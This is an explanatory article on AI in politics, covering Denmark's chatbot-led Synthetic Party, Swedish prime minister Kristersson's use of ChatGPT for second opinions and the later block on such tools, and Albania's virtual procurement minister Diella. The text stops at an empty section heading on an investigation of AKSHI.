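# Politicians and governments relying on AI: Kristersson's ChatGPT remarks, Albania's Diella and Denmark's Synthetic Party

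## Three uses of AI in politics, and Denmark's Synthetic Party

Politicians and governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) for tasks central to their jobs, such as weighing a decision, awarding public money or speaking for voters. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asks chatbots for a second opinion. A month later Albania's government gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister and promised it would clean up public procurement, the state's purchase of goods, works and services. An earlier, more playful case came from Denmark, where a group of artists founded the Synthetic Party in 2022 and put a chatbot at its head.

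ECPR, a European association of political scientists, groups Diella and the Synthetic Party together as "synthetic politics", in which AI systems simulate, complement or even replace political actors. Complementing a minister raises different problems from replacing one, so it helps to sort the cases by what the AI does. With *advice*, a person uses the AI's output as one input, but still makes the decision and is responsible for it. With *delegation*, the AI's output becomes the decision unless a person intervenes. *Representation* means speaking or acting politically on behalf of a group of people, which an AI could be said to do without deciding anything.

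These uses differ in who makes the decision, who can stop it and who answers for it. If a minister asks a chatbot what is wrong with a draft law, reads the reply and goes ahead with the law anyway, the minister made the decision and could have dropped it, and parliament can hold the minister to account. If a ministry's software rejects incomplete bids for a road contract unless an official objects, the software makes the decision, and the official's power to stop it is useful only to the extent that the official checks the rejections. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn advice into delegation even when the rules stay the same.

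Software cannot take over *accountability*, an office-holder's duty to explain a decision and bear the consequences, including removal. An engineer can switch a program off, but the program loses nothing, and the people who chose it or obeyed it can still be asked why. For the same reason, it matters whether the person in office is a *figurehead*, someone who formally holds the office while other people or a system make the decisions. When an AI is said to represent people, it also matters whether they chose it, whether they can correct or dismiss it, and whether anyone answers to them.

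Advice can gradually become representation. Politiken's *Politiker om ai* (2026) quotes a Danish politician who likens AI to a speechwriter, a secretary or an adviser, and asks how much help elected politicians may take before the AI speaks on their behalf. In May 2023, prime minister Mette Frederiksen read parliament a passage written by ChatGPT and then told members that ChatGPT had written it. By the test above, this was still advice, because she chose to read the passage and had to stand by it, as she would have with a human speechwriter's draft.

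All of these cases involve chatbots or something close to them. A chatbot is a program that answers in ordinary language. The ones here are built on large language models, which developers train on vast amounts of text. A model writes by repeatedly computing which words probably come next and adding one. The training favours text that resembles what people write, and a false sentence can resemble it just as well as a true one. A chatbot can therefore answer a question its training text barely covered in the same assured prose it uses to name the capital of France. PSA Parliaments, a group of scholars who study legislatures, lists these errors, or "hallucinations", among the well-documented problems of generative AI in parliamentary work. Developers also tend to adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers. Because people like agreement, a chatbot may favour answers that match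 what the user already thinks.

### How the Synthetic Party worked

The artist group Computer Lars and the MindFuture Foundation, a non-profit organisation for art and technology, founded the party in May 2022. Its creator and usual spokesman is Asker Bryld Staunæs, an artist and researcher who later made it the subject of a doctoral project. Ujazdowski Castle's *Computer Lars*, a page from a Warsaw art centre, names the group's founders as Staunæs, Benjamin Asger Krog Møller and Marcel Proust. Proust, the French novelist, died in 1922, and "Computer Lars" is an anagram of his name. His inclusion suggests that the party should not be taken entirely literally.

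The group first gathered the writings of small parties that had failed to enter the Danish parliament since 1970, more than 200 parties according to Ujazdowski Castle's *Leader Lars of the Synthetic Party*. These ranged from the far-right Hard Line to joke parties such as the Vodka Party. The artists then fine-tuned a language model on the writings, which means they trained an existing model further on this smaller set of texts until its output resembled them. The model generated policies, which the party published as its programme on the blogging site Medium.

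The public could talk to the chatbot Leader Lars on Discord, a chat platform, by starting a message with an exclamation mark. It understood English but replied in Danish, according to Vice's *This Danish Political Party Is Led by an AI*. In an interview excerpted in Aarhus University's *Article on Asker Bryld Staunæs' project and the importance of language*, Staunæs described trying to simulate the "more messy language" of citizens who care about politics but have no training in public speaking. The conversations went into a dataset for further fine-tuning, so that, as Staunæs told Vice, users partly developed the AI every time they talked to it. Party members would stand for election in place of Leader Lars, committed to carrying out the platform that the model had produced.

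That platform proposed a universal basic income of 100,000 kroner a month, about $13,700 at the time and more than double the average Danish salary. When Vice asked Leader Lars whether it supported a basic income, it replied that it did, because this would reduce poverty and inequality and give everyone a safety net. When asked, it added that AI should help set the level because it could help assess need objectively. The safety-net argument could support any basic income, and the printed answers mention neither the 100,000 kroner figure nor how to pay for it, so they barely address the party's specific proposal.

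Many of the policies could also contradict one another. Staunæs defended this, telling Vice that old-fashioned AI worked by symbolic rules and could uphold a principle of non-contradiction, whereas machine learning amplifies tendencies within a large pool of opinions. If the results clash, he said, perhaps they do so "in an interesting way and expand our imagination about what is possible". This is a fair account of the technology, since a model trained on both Hard Line and the Vodka Party is unlikely to produce one coherent outlook. But it is a much weaker defence of a party programme, because a member of parliament has to vote for or against a bill, and a person must choose when the programme supports both sides.

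Staunæs largely conceded this. He said that in parliament the AI would power the policies and the agenda, while the humans would interpret it and act as its "medium". Someone interpreting contradictory text has a great deal of freedom. The artists had also picked the archive and curated the output, the members could have stopped any proposal by declining to act on it, and only the members could have lost a seat. The party calls Leader Lars its figurehead, but strictly speaking the word would have suited the members better if they had kept their promise to the letter, because they would have held the seats while a system made the decisions. If they had interpreted the AI freely, the Synthetic Party would have been a small human party with an unusual way of drafting policy.

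### The claim to speak for non-voters

The founders wanted Leader Lars to speak for Denmark's non-voters, a group that Vice put at 20 percent of Danes. That figure looks too high, since The Local's *Could next party in Danish parliament be led by AI?* (2022) put non-voters at around 15 percent in the 2019 election, the last before the party's launch. The article also reported the party's belief that non-voters stayed away because no traditional party appealed to them. Staunæs calls the party's approach to representing them "algorithmic representation". According to his earlier research profile at Aarhus University, non-voters by definition have no party of their own on the ballot, and more than 200 small parties make up an opposition outside parliament. A language model trained on the words of those parties might give non-voters a form of representation.

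This does not follow, because people skip elections when they are ill, busy, bored, angry or content with whoever wins, and only some do so because they lack a party they want to vote for. Those who do lack one may not want any of these parties. Hard Line was on the ballot in 2019, so that year's non-voters could have chosen it and did not. The writers of fringe manifestos are also an odd proxy for non-voters. Staunæs described them to Vice as people who have formed their own political vision but lack the money or resources to realise it. Someone who founds a party and drafts a programme cares about elections more than most people do, and there is no reason to think that such a person's opinions match those of non-voters. Staunæs has since written that the training material also included "non-voter documents", but does not say what they were or whose views they recorded.

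The non-voters chose neither the texts nor the party, and most of them have presumably never heard of Leader Lars. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* identifies a general difficulty with AI stand-ins for absent people: a simulation can in theory cover everyone at once, but the people it simulates cannot update how it represents them. The party had a partial answer, since anyone could add to the data on Discord. But this reached only the people who chose to take part, and many of them were not Danish voters. Staunæs spoke of users "around the globe" submitting new perspectives.

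He replies that the party never offered a copy of the people's voice. According to the abstract of his December 2023 talk in Aarhus University's *CLAI talks* (2023), the party "cannot aim to convert non-voters into voters" and gives form to their choice not to take part. The abstract also states that the theory's truth does not depend on election results. In *Scripting the Spectacle*, Staunæs (2026) calls the campaign a form of electoral guerrilla theatre and a tactical media operation. The aim was democratic as well as artistic. He told Vice that artistic means could bring AI into democracy, where people can hold it accountable, and he criticised earlier "virtual politicians", such as New Zealand's SAM, for passing off an AI as an objective candidate.

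As art, the experiment achieved a good deal. It gave the public a working example of an AI-led party six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Staunæs counts more than 500 media citations. But the reply also means giving up the claim that made the party famous, that it speaks for non-voters. If nothing non-voters say or do could show that Leader Lars misrepresents them, then the party is a work about them and does not speak on their behalf in any ordinary sense. Staunæs made a more modest and more convincing suggestion in the interview on language. He said that people who are ignored by those in power because they write badly could use ChatGPT to put their own views more clearly. This uses AI for advice and leaves the speaking to the citizen, who reads the text, changes it and decides whether to post it.

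### Signatures, elections and what came after

The Synthetic Party has never stood in a parliamentary election. In October 2022, weeks before that year's vote, it had 11 of the 20,000 signatures it needed. By December 2023 it had 21. The next election required 20,195, according to DKNYT's *Lars Boje Mathiesens nye parti hedder Borgernes Parti*. The new party in that report, the Citizens' Party of the sitting member of parliament Lars Boje Mathiesen, did qualify and won 2.13 percent of the vote in 2026. Electoral Geography's *Denmark. Legislative Election 2026* lists twelve parties that together won 99.9 percent of the vote, and the Synthetic Party is not among them. People who do not vote might not sign forms either, so the low count does not refute the theory about what they think, but it does mean that hardly anyone authorised the party to speak for them.

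Since then the party has appeared mostly in galleries. From February to April 2025, Staunæs brought Leader Lars together with AI parties and virtual politicians from Japan, Sweden, Finland, New Zealand, Brazil, Egypt and Poland for *Synthetic Summit*, an exhibition at Kunsthal Aarhus staged as a world congress. The congress adopted a joint resolution calling for a transparent, open-source democracy that is continuously and collectively revised, and for AI representatives that amplify marginal voices. In a follow-up exhibition in Linz, Austria, in February and March 2026, a group of chatbots worked under rules that Staunæs had derived from the resolution.

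*Democracy as a Governance Algorithm*, in which Staunæs sets out the theory behind those rules, contains a sharper test than anything in the party's own programme. It requires that the people whom a system governs be able to interrupt it and change how it operates. A system that works flawlessly and in full view scores zero if they cannot alter it. Leader Lars governs nobody, so the test does not strictly apply. Still, a Dane who did not vote in 2019 and disliked what the chatbot proposed in his name could only join the Discord server and argue. Staunæs and Malý, in *Synthetic Chamber*, have since applied algorithmic representation to a proposed assembly in which several AI agents exchange reasons. Staunæs is also developing a new party, MIT KI ("with AI"), for the 2027 mayoral election in Linz.

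## AI as adviser: Ulf Kristersson's second opinions

Ulf Kristersson told the Swedish business newspaper Dagens industri that he used AI "quite often", if only "for a second opinion". He never proposed that a chatbot should hold office or speak for voters. When the interview was published on 3 August 2025, Kristersson, the leader of the centre-right Moderate Party, had been prime minister for almost three years. As Thanh Danh reported in *AI in government?* (2025), he named two tools, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. He gave two examples of what he asks: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" He said other members of the cabinet also used AI in their daily work. He thought it could help experts and advisers, and the government wanted it to help the national administration process large amounts of data.

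In the remarks that foreign media quoted, Kristersson did not say how often "quite often" was, name a decision or give an example of a policy that he changed after reading an answer. Thanh Danh still wrote in its headline that the prime minister turned to ChatGPT "for decisions". PC Gamer's *'We didn't vote for ChatGPT'* described the interview as an admission that he should probably have kept to himself, and its Canadian writer was reminded of a former prime minister of Canada who took part in seances. But people ask what others have done before they decide, and by Kristersson's own account he took advice from the chatbots and made the decisions himself.

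His best defence starts from the two questions, which a careful leader would put to any adviser. Asking what others have done can save a government from adopting a policy a neighbouring country has tried and dropped. Asking whether the opposite is right helps counter the agreement that builds up in an office where everyone works for the same person. An official may hesitate to tell the prime minister that his plan is backwards for fear of losing a promotion, a risk a chatbot doesn't face.

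Mathias Sundin, a member of Sweden's AI Commission, said that Kristersson had "used AI correctly". He pointed out that developers train language models on "the entire Internet and hundreds of thousands of books". Sundin was not a neutral judge, because Kristersson's government had appointed the commission in 2023 and, according to the Government of Sweden's *Sweden leading the way in artificial intelligence*, based its digital strategy partly on the commission's conclusions. The breadth of the training data may explain why a chatbot can comment on almost any policy, but it is not a reason to believe the answer.

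The political analyst Elias Rosell took a different view, writing that it was "only a matter of time" before AI became common in politics. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that politicians should use AI.

### What the prime minister types

Whatever a prime minister types into ChatGPT goes to servers controlled by the company that developed it. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer science researcher at Karlstad University, warned about the security risks of politicians using it. Kristersson's spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, replied that "naturally it is not security sensitive information that ends up there" and said the prime minister used the answers "more as a ballpark".

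Jakob Ohlsson, a consultant and self-described AI enthusiast, argued in the newspaper Expressen that this was not good enough. As PC Gamer quotes him in translation, "a competent analyst can piece together the government's strategic thinking from small clues". Ohlsson was glad that the prime minister was curious about new technology but called his approach amateurish. He wrote that Kristersson was entering his political thoughts into a model he did not understand, owned by a company he did not control. Its servers were in the United States, whose political future Ohlsson considered highly unpredictable.

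Kristersson's own example strengthens Ohlsson's argument. Anyone who asks a chatbot whether Sweden should "think the complete opposite" must first tell it what Sweden is thinking. Much of that will already be public, because governments announce their plans and defend them in parliament. But they do not announce which plans the prime minister has doubts about, and a request for a second opinion can reveal those doubts. A month of such questions could be useful to a foreign negotiator even if none of them contained a secret.

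Samuelsson's assurance therefore addresses the obvious worry, that Kristersson might paste in a classified document, but largely fails to address Ohlsson's. Using Le Chat helps a little, since its developer is French, but not with the questions he sends to ChatGPT. Still, the critics described a risk without pointing to a leak, and how serious that risk is depends on what Kristersson typed.

### Whether the answers are any good

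Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University, raised the most widely reported objection. According to Thanh Danh, she told Dagens Nyheter that AI cannot offer truly objective political opinions, and that the more Kristersson relied on it for simple things, the greater the risk that he would become overconfident in it. "It is a slippery slope," she said. "We must demand that reliability can be guaranteed. We didn't vote for ChatGPT."

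How much reliability matters depends on which of his questions Kristersson is asking. "What have others done?" has a true answer. If a chatbot replies that Finland tried a similar tax and abolished it, an official can check, but the danger is that nobody does. Signe Krantz, a writer and lecturer, added in the newspaper Aftonbladet that an expert may need longer to correct the AI's mistakes than to do the job from scratch. This is a fair point about a long memo, but it is less convincing about a short list of countries to look into, which an official can discard if it turns out to be wrong.

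"Should we think the complete opposite?" has no answer that anyone could look up, but a chatbot can give Kristersson arguments, which he can judge on their merits whatever their source. "Second opinion" is a slightly misleading name for this, though. A doctor's second opinion is informative because the doctor might have agreed with the first. A chatbot asked for the opposite case will normally supply one whether the original plan was good or terrible, so Kristersson learns almost nothing about the plan from the fact that it did.

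Krantz also warned that chatbots tend to agree with the user. Kristersson's habit of asking for disagreement is better in this respect than the usual one, because it at least tells the chatbot that he does not want praise. But if he finds the opposing case weak, he may become more confident in his own view, even though he has learned only that one chatbot argued the case badly.

Dignum's point about objectivity also applies to human advisers, some of whom have their jobs precisely because they share the party's views. But a prime minister knows whose side they are on and can allow for it. A chatbot's slant comes from its training, which the user never sees. Comparing ChatGPT with Le Chat would expose some of this slant, though the two models may well share it if they were trained on much the same text.

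Tobias Wikström defended the prime minister in a Dagens industri editorial as "absolutely right about AI technology". He wrote that Kristersson of course understood that online answers can't be trusted, whether or not AI produced them. PC Gamer wondered why, in that case, anyone would bother asking. Journalists and detectives often pursue unreliable tips, because even these can lead somewhere nobody had thought to look. But Wikström's defence depends on someone checking the AI's answers, and he offered no evidence that anyone does beyond his confidence that Kristersson knows better than to believe them.

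The Swedish state has other uses for AI whose reliability is easier to defend. The Government of Sweden cites the Swedish Forest Agency, which applies image recognition to aerial and satellite data to find spruces infested with bark beetles, and a model that the unemployment insurance inspectorate built to find mistaken benefit payments. Foresters can inspect the trees and case officers can check the files, so both agencies can measure how often their systems are right. Nobody can measure this for advice on whether to reverse a policy. If Dignum's demand for guaranteed reliability applies to such advice, neither chatbots nor human advisers meet it.

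### "We didn't vote for ChatGPT"

Dignum's last sentence, which made the headlines, is true, but it is also true of everyone else who advises the prime minister. Swedes do not vote for his staff, or directly for him. Sveriges riksdag's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026), a notice from the Swedish parliament, explains that a candidate becomes prime minister unless at least 175 of its 349 members vote against. When parliament approved Kristersson for another term on 30 November 2026, 127 members voted for him and 158 against. Parliament can question and remove him regardless of who advises him.

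The phrase works better as a warning about where the habit could lead, which is how Dignum used it. If Kristersson started adopting the answers instead of weighing them, an American or French company's product would be shaping Swedish policy without anyone having agreed to it. His remarks neither show that this had happened nor rule it out.

Krantz put the democratic worry more practically, asking why the prime minister would consult "random number generators" when he has a "large and well-paid staff of experts". The label is unfair, but the question is a good one. An expert in a ministry can say where a figure came from, warn him next week that it has changed, and lose standing if it was wrong. But Kristersson spoke of a *second* opinion, which implies that he already has a first, and nothing he said suggests that he had stopped listening to his staff. Krantz's objection is much weaker if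 he consults the chatbot after the experts.

### Consulting a chatbot and repeating it

Earlier that summer, Kristersson's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, had reportedly given a speech in which she attributed to a writer a quotation that an AI tool had made up. Busch remained responsible for her speech, so the AI was still formally an adviser, but this was a worse way to use it than Kristersson's. He or an official can still catch a false answer on his screen before it affects anything, whereas a false quotation in a speech has already reached the public and harms the writer, who had no part in the conversation with the AI.

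Some politicians say they check what the AI gives them. Graham Leadbitter, a Scottish member of parliament, has written that he uses AI for speeches because it helps him sift through dense reading. According to Euronews (2025), he chooses the subject and the evidence, asks for a specific type of document, and checks that the result "accords with what I want to achieve". Choosing the evidence is a safeguard because it gives him something to compare the draft with. The final check is weaker, because an invented quotation that suits the speech would pass it and could be caught only by looking for the original.

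The public knows about Kristersson's use of ChatGPT only from his own description and his spokesman's assurance. More is known about Peter Kyle, the British science minister. In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist revealed that it had obtained his ChatGPT prompts using freedom-of-information law. According to *Large language models in government*, an article in the online encyclopedia Cliffipedia, Kyle had asked for policy advice, suggestions of podcasts to appear on and definitions of scientific terms. Sam Sharps of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, defended him.

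The three kinds of request deserve different reactions. A science minister who looks up a scientific term is preparing for his job, and a poor choice of podcast wastes an hour of his time. The policy questions come closest to what Kristersson described, and what Kyle did next would matter most for these, but the prompts can't show that. They do show what a minister gave away and what he was willing to ask a machine, which are two of the things Kristersson's critics wanted to know. Kristersson's own prompts are not known to be public, so outsiders have to trust Samuelsson's statement that they contained nothing sensitive. In one respect a chatbot could even make a government more open, since a minister who asks an adviser the same question in a corridor leaves no text for a journalist to request.

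### Sweden blocks ChatGPT and Claude

Almost fifteen months after the interview, Kristersson's own administration restricted ChatGPT, one of the two tools he had named. From Monday 26 October 2026, staff of the Government Offices could no longer reach ChatGPT or Anthropic's chatbot Claude from their work computers. *Regeringskansliet uppges spärra AI-tjänster* (2026), a report from the Swedish news agency TT published by Dagens PS, credits the story to Swedish public radio, which had seen internal information. The Government Offices, which comprise the Prime Minister's Office and the ministries (Jørgenrud, *Sverige blokkerer ChatGPT og Claude i departementene*, 2026), made the decision themselves. The ban applies to the browser-based versions, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026).

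The aim was to move staff to approved services such as Microsoft's Copilot. Mikael Wettercrantz, the digitalisation director, wrote on the intranet that using AI services without an agreement could have "consequences for our information security". Some staff can still use ChatGPT and Claude through a special platform, which Dolejš identifies as Intric in *Švédská vláda blokuje ChatGPT a Claude na služebních počítačích*. The Government Offices had already restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and they tightened Copilot's security after an internal review. The Swedish Tax Agency and the National Board of Institutional Care, which runs compulsory care homes, have also introduced blocks, and the Enforcement Authority, which collects debts, was considering one.

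Copilot comes with a security agreement, which can bind the supplier. Enikos' *Σουηδία* (2026), a Greek report that draws on Euronews, describes the fear that without contractual guarantees a company might store what officials type or use it to train its models. Enikos also reports that the decision followed an audit of AI use at Sweden's transport agency, though TT's account does not connect the two. According to Dolejš, the audit found that staff had put sensitive information into ten different AI tools.

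This is awkward for Samuelsson, whose reply of August 2025 relied on the user's discretion. The Government Offices have now decided that discretion is not enough for their staff, and the transport audit suggests that they have good reason. Fischer-Hübner's concern has in effect become policy, but Ohlsson's doubts about the political future of the United States remain, because a contract with Microsoft, another American company, cannot settle them. The government had been urging public agencies to use more AI, and the block does not mean that it has turned against the technology. The European Commission took a similar course in 2024, when it gave its staff its own tool, GPT@EC, for drafting and summarising documents.

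It is unclear whether the block covers ministers. TT refers to the staff's work computers but does not mention ministers, phones or Le Chat. The Prime Minister's Office is part of the Government Offices, so the block presumably covers its employees, but it may not cover the prime minister.

Kristersson was a caretaker prime minister when the block began, having resigned on 17 September, four days after the general election. Parliament re-elected him in November as head of a four-party minority coalition, which, according to Xinhua's *Swedish parliament re-elects Kristersson as PM* (2026), was due to take office on 4 December. If the rule applies to him, he can still ask Copilot the same two questions.

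## AI as decision-maker: Albania's virtual minister Diella

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made a far bolder promise about AI than Kristersson did. In September 2025 he appointed Diella, whose name comes from the Albanian word for "sun", to his new cabinet to oversee all public procurement. According to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025), Rama argued that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism. He promised that tenders, in which firms bid for state contracts, would be "100 percent free from corruption". Taken literally, this meant delegating procurement decisions to AI across the country. More than a year later, no public evidence shows that Diella has decided any tender, and the government has not fully explained how it would.

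The corruption Rama wanted to tackle is real. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026), a policy paper for the think tank European Movement Albania, cites figures of 30 former high officials prosecuted and 10 convicted in corruption cases. Transparency International, which ranks countries by how corrupt their public sector appears, puts Albania 91st out of 182. The Albanian Government prefers to cite SIGMA, a joint initiative of the OECD and the European Union, which it says ranked Albania's procurement system first in the Western Balkans by a wide margin. The two rankings are compatible, since a country can have good procurement rules and officials who get around them.

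### From chatbot to minister

Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the website through which Albanians use most public services. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) launched it in January 2025 to answer typed questions and direct people to the right service. A later version added a voice and an animated avatar, a woman in the traditional dress of the northern region of Zadrima, with the face and voice of the actor Anila Bisha. By mid-2025 Diella had helped people obtain more than 36,000 documents, which e-Albania's existing software still produced.

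AKSHI's AI laboratory worked with Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, instead of training its own language model. AKSHI wrote the scripts and workflows that steer the replies. In a system of this kind, the model receives the user's request along with the agency's instructions and writes a reply in fluent Albanian. The scripts determine which services that reply can start, so they largely fix what the chatbot can do. Making the chatbot a minister changes neither the model nor the scripts. It was built for tasks such as finding the form for a birth certificate, and someone has to write and test new software before it can compare bids for a bridge.

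The German broadcaster DW reported that the Albanian government had offered no details about Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist with 17 years of experience, told DW that Diella was for the moment "just a chatbot" and could not act on its own. He thought AI could support government decisions if people trained and monitored it properly. In a 2026 DW report, he still saw no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

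The promotion took two presidential decrees. On 12 September 2025, President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister and, in the same decree, made him responsible for creating and running a virtual AI minister. A second decree, on 15 September, appointed the cabinet. The legal duty therefore fell on Rama, who would have to answer for whatever Diella did.

### Twenty-five minutes in parliament

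On 18 September Rama played parliament a video speech in which Diella's avatar said, "I'm not here to replace people, but to help them." Opposition members banged on their desks and shouted over the prime minister until the speaker stopped the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation*. Parliament had been due to discuss the new cabinet and its programme. Instead, 82 members of Rama's Socialist Party voted in favour of them, while the opposition protested and took no part.

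Gazment Bardhi, who leads the parliamentary group of the opposition Democratic Party, dismissed Diella as propaganda and accused the government of using it as a "virtual façade" to conceal theft on a huge scale. The propaganda charge has held up fairly well, since Diella had the title of minister long before anyone could point to ministerial work it had done. The charge of hiding thefts would require evidence of thefts that Diella helped to hide, which a video cannot provide. The government also took office without the customary debate on its programme, a definite loss for which the opposition shares the blame, because its members drowned the debate out.

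The government replies that Diella's decisions will be auditable, meaning that an outsider could trace how the system reached them. IntelliNews noted that the government had yet to explain in full how Diella would oversee tenders. Supporters can also point to the Global Future Fit Seal, an award for forward-looking innovation in government. The World Governments Summit in Dubai gave Diella the award in February 2026, after choosing it from more than 1,500 submissions. But outsiders can audit decisions only after Diella has made them, and the award is little evidence of results.

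Bisha had agreed to lend her face and voice to the assistant on e-Albania under a contract that ran until December 2025. She then saw her likeness address parliament as a member of the government. She told DW that the appearance had worried her and that she sometimes feared what her digital double would say. She sued the government, alleging that it had used her face and voice without permission to create the virtual minister. The government denied misusing her likeness. It is unclear whether a court has ruled on the claim.

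The dispute is about what the actor agreed to. Permission to use her face to help people find a form does not obviously extend to defending a cabinet, and she may have to live with the minister's reputation. However, if the contract covered any use of the avatar, the government would have a reasonable answer.

### Can software be a minister?

The legal objection is that Diella is neither a citizen nor an adult. Article 103 of Albania's constitution allows anyone eligible to be a member of parliament to become a minister, and Article 45 gives the right to stand for election to citizens aged 18 or over. Thirty-nine Democratic members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul the passages in the two decrees that concern the virtual minister. They argued that the president had invented a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or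 the law.

On 8 October 2026 a majority of the judges rejected the request. According to the court's statement, which appears in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), none of three possible grounds for hearing the case applied. The court can review general rules, but the judges found that the passages affected only Rama and laid down no general rule. It can settle disputes over powers between state bodies, but the 39 members were not a party to such a dispute. It can also check whether an official is eligible for office, but the judges found that the case involved no official to check.

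The full reasoning followed on 9 November. According to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court described the virtual minister as an AI program without legal capacity or rights, so the rules on who may hold office do not apply to it. The court said Diella is not a ministry either, because it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility. It regards Diella as a tool for processing data in public procurement, a description that fits the government's plan more closely than anything Diella is known to have done.

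The argument works only if the decrees never gave Diella a minister's powers. Otherwise it is circular, because Diella would escape the test for ministers by being the kind of thing that would fail it. The court was firm on this point, holding that the use of a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. The opposition lost its case, but the court accepted much of its argument. Rama kept the title of minister for Diella, but according to the court it carries no office, so Diella is not even a figurehead in the strict sense. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have annulled the passages as unconstitutional. Their position has the advantage of taking the word "minister" seriously, whereas the majority left the word in force without any meaning.

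Rama had accepted the principle two weeks before the ruling. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 25 September, which Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports, he said that Albania had not created Diella to transfer sovereignty from people to machines. "No machine carries democratic legitimacy," he added, and every decision that affects the public must still have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account. This position is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the original promise a year earlier, when Diella's attraction was that it lacked the weaknesses of human officials.

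Hasanaliaj (2026), in *Albania's AI Turn*, asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. The law is now fairly clear that the officials who were in charge before still are, but in practice the answer depends on how much of the work they hand over.

### What an AI could do in a tender

Under the plan described in *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, Diella would help to draft the terms of a tender, specify which firms are eligible, set price limits and verify that bidders' documents are complete and valid. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage before they became official, and the system would keep a record of the steps. If the expert does review them, Diella would be advising rather than deciding, despite its title. The arrangement also leaves a gap in Rama's promise, because firms could still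 try to bribe the expert.

In an invented example of where AI could help, two firms bid for a contract. Bid A costs 100 and scores 70 out of 100 for quality, while bid B costs 110 and scores 90. Each bid's price score is the lowest price divided by the bid's own price, times 100, so A gets 100 and B gets 90.9. The final score is a weighted average of the price and quality scores.

| Weight of price and quality | Bid A | Bid B | Winner |
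|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 88 | 90.5 | B |
| 80% and 20% | 94 | 90.7 | A |

Suppose the weights are 60 and 40, and a corrupt evaluator wants A to win. The evaluator can mark B's quality at 83 instead of 90, which lowers B's total to 87.7, enough for A to win. Few outsiders could prove that 83 was the wrong mark. A system that applied the same criteria to every bid and recorded each step would give the evaluator less room to do this, and there would be a record if anyone overruled it. The procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed similarly argued that AI could give evaluators guiding questions, replace vague verdicts such as "sufficient" with numbers, and limit outside influence by controlling who has access to the documents.

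But even a flawless scorer would not stop the person who sets the weights from steering the contract. If price counts for 60% of the score, it correctly picks B, and if price counts for 80%, it correctly picks A. The two bids tie at 68.75%, so an official who expects a cheap, mediocre bid from a friend's firm only has to set the weight of price above that. The official doesn't need to know the exact bids in advance, only what sort of bids the firms usually make. A cruder method is to exclude B before scoring starts by writing an eligibility rule it cannot meet. The record would show the rule and the weights but not why they were chosen, and there are honest reasons to give price more weight in some contracts than in others.

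The arithmetic in the table also needs no AI, since a spreadsheet could do it. A language model could add the quality score by reading hundreds of pages and judging that one proposal deserves 70 and the other 90. Judgment matters most in this part of the work, and a log of every step does not show that the judgment was right. Brojka warns that if developers train the system on past tenders that involved hidden corruption, it would go on favouring the same firms and help make the result look legitimate. The Public Procurement Agency would have to filter out the suspect tenders before training, and some of its older records are not digital.

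### What the law allows and what Rama has announced

Albania changed its procurement law in 2024, a year before Diella joined the cabinet. According to Brojka, the amendments let the authorities use AI to help draft requests for proposals, to support electronic auctions and a purchasing system that stays open to new suppliers, to process complaints, and to monitor how firms carry out their contracts. These uses do not include choosing the winner. The provision on complaints comes closest to delegating a decision, because software could automatically freeze or unfreeze a tender depending on the response to a complaint.

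Brojka finds the amendments permissive but vague. They do not specify what kind of AI the government has in mind, what risks it sees or which institution would be liable when something goes wrong. She sent questions to AKSHI and had received no reply by the time she published in May 2026, when the national AI strategy was still a draft. She concludes that nothing yet supports the claim that AI will reduce corruption in Albanian procurement, and she calls Rama's announcement of Diella "political communication". She also understands that AKSHI will buy a different AI system for procurement, in which case Diella may never handle a tender.

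On 31 October 2026, Rama presented Diella 4.0, which is meant to carry out services on e-Albania when the user asks. According to Gazeta Shqip's *Rama prezanton “Diellën 4.0”, cilat janë risitë*, he told people that they could give the command and listen to music while Diella did the work. This would be a real advance on a chatbot that directs users to the right form, but citizens would be delegating only their own administrative tasks, and the system would have no say over public money.

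Rama still describes AI-run procurement as a future goal. During a visit to Paris in November, he said he aimed to have public procurement run entirely with AI, as Aleksi (2026) reported for Albania's public broadcaster in *“IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*. A week later he presented a new model of centralised purchasing in which, according to Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), AI will analyse risk. He also announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, who will join Diella in the new system, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated government notice from the Media and Information Agency, reports that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, also described bringing AI into procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year.

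Analysing risk is a much smaller job than awarding contracts, but a more credible one. Other countries already do it. Brojka mentions Alice, which Brazil's federal auditors use to look for signs of fraud in tenders, and a Spanish early-warning system for potentially corrupt tenders. Such a tool does not need to be a minister, and it can be useful even when it is often wrong, if an official investigates its warnings.

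In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning an AI assistant for each Socialist member of parliament. It is unclear whether any of the assistants are in use.

### The investigation of AKSHI

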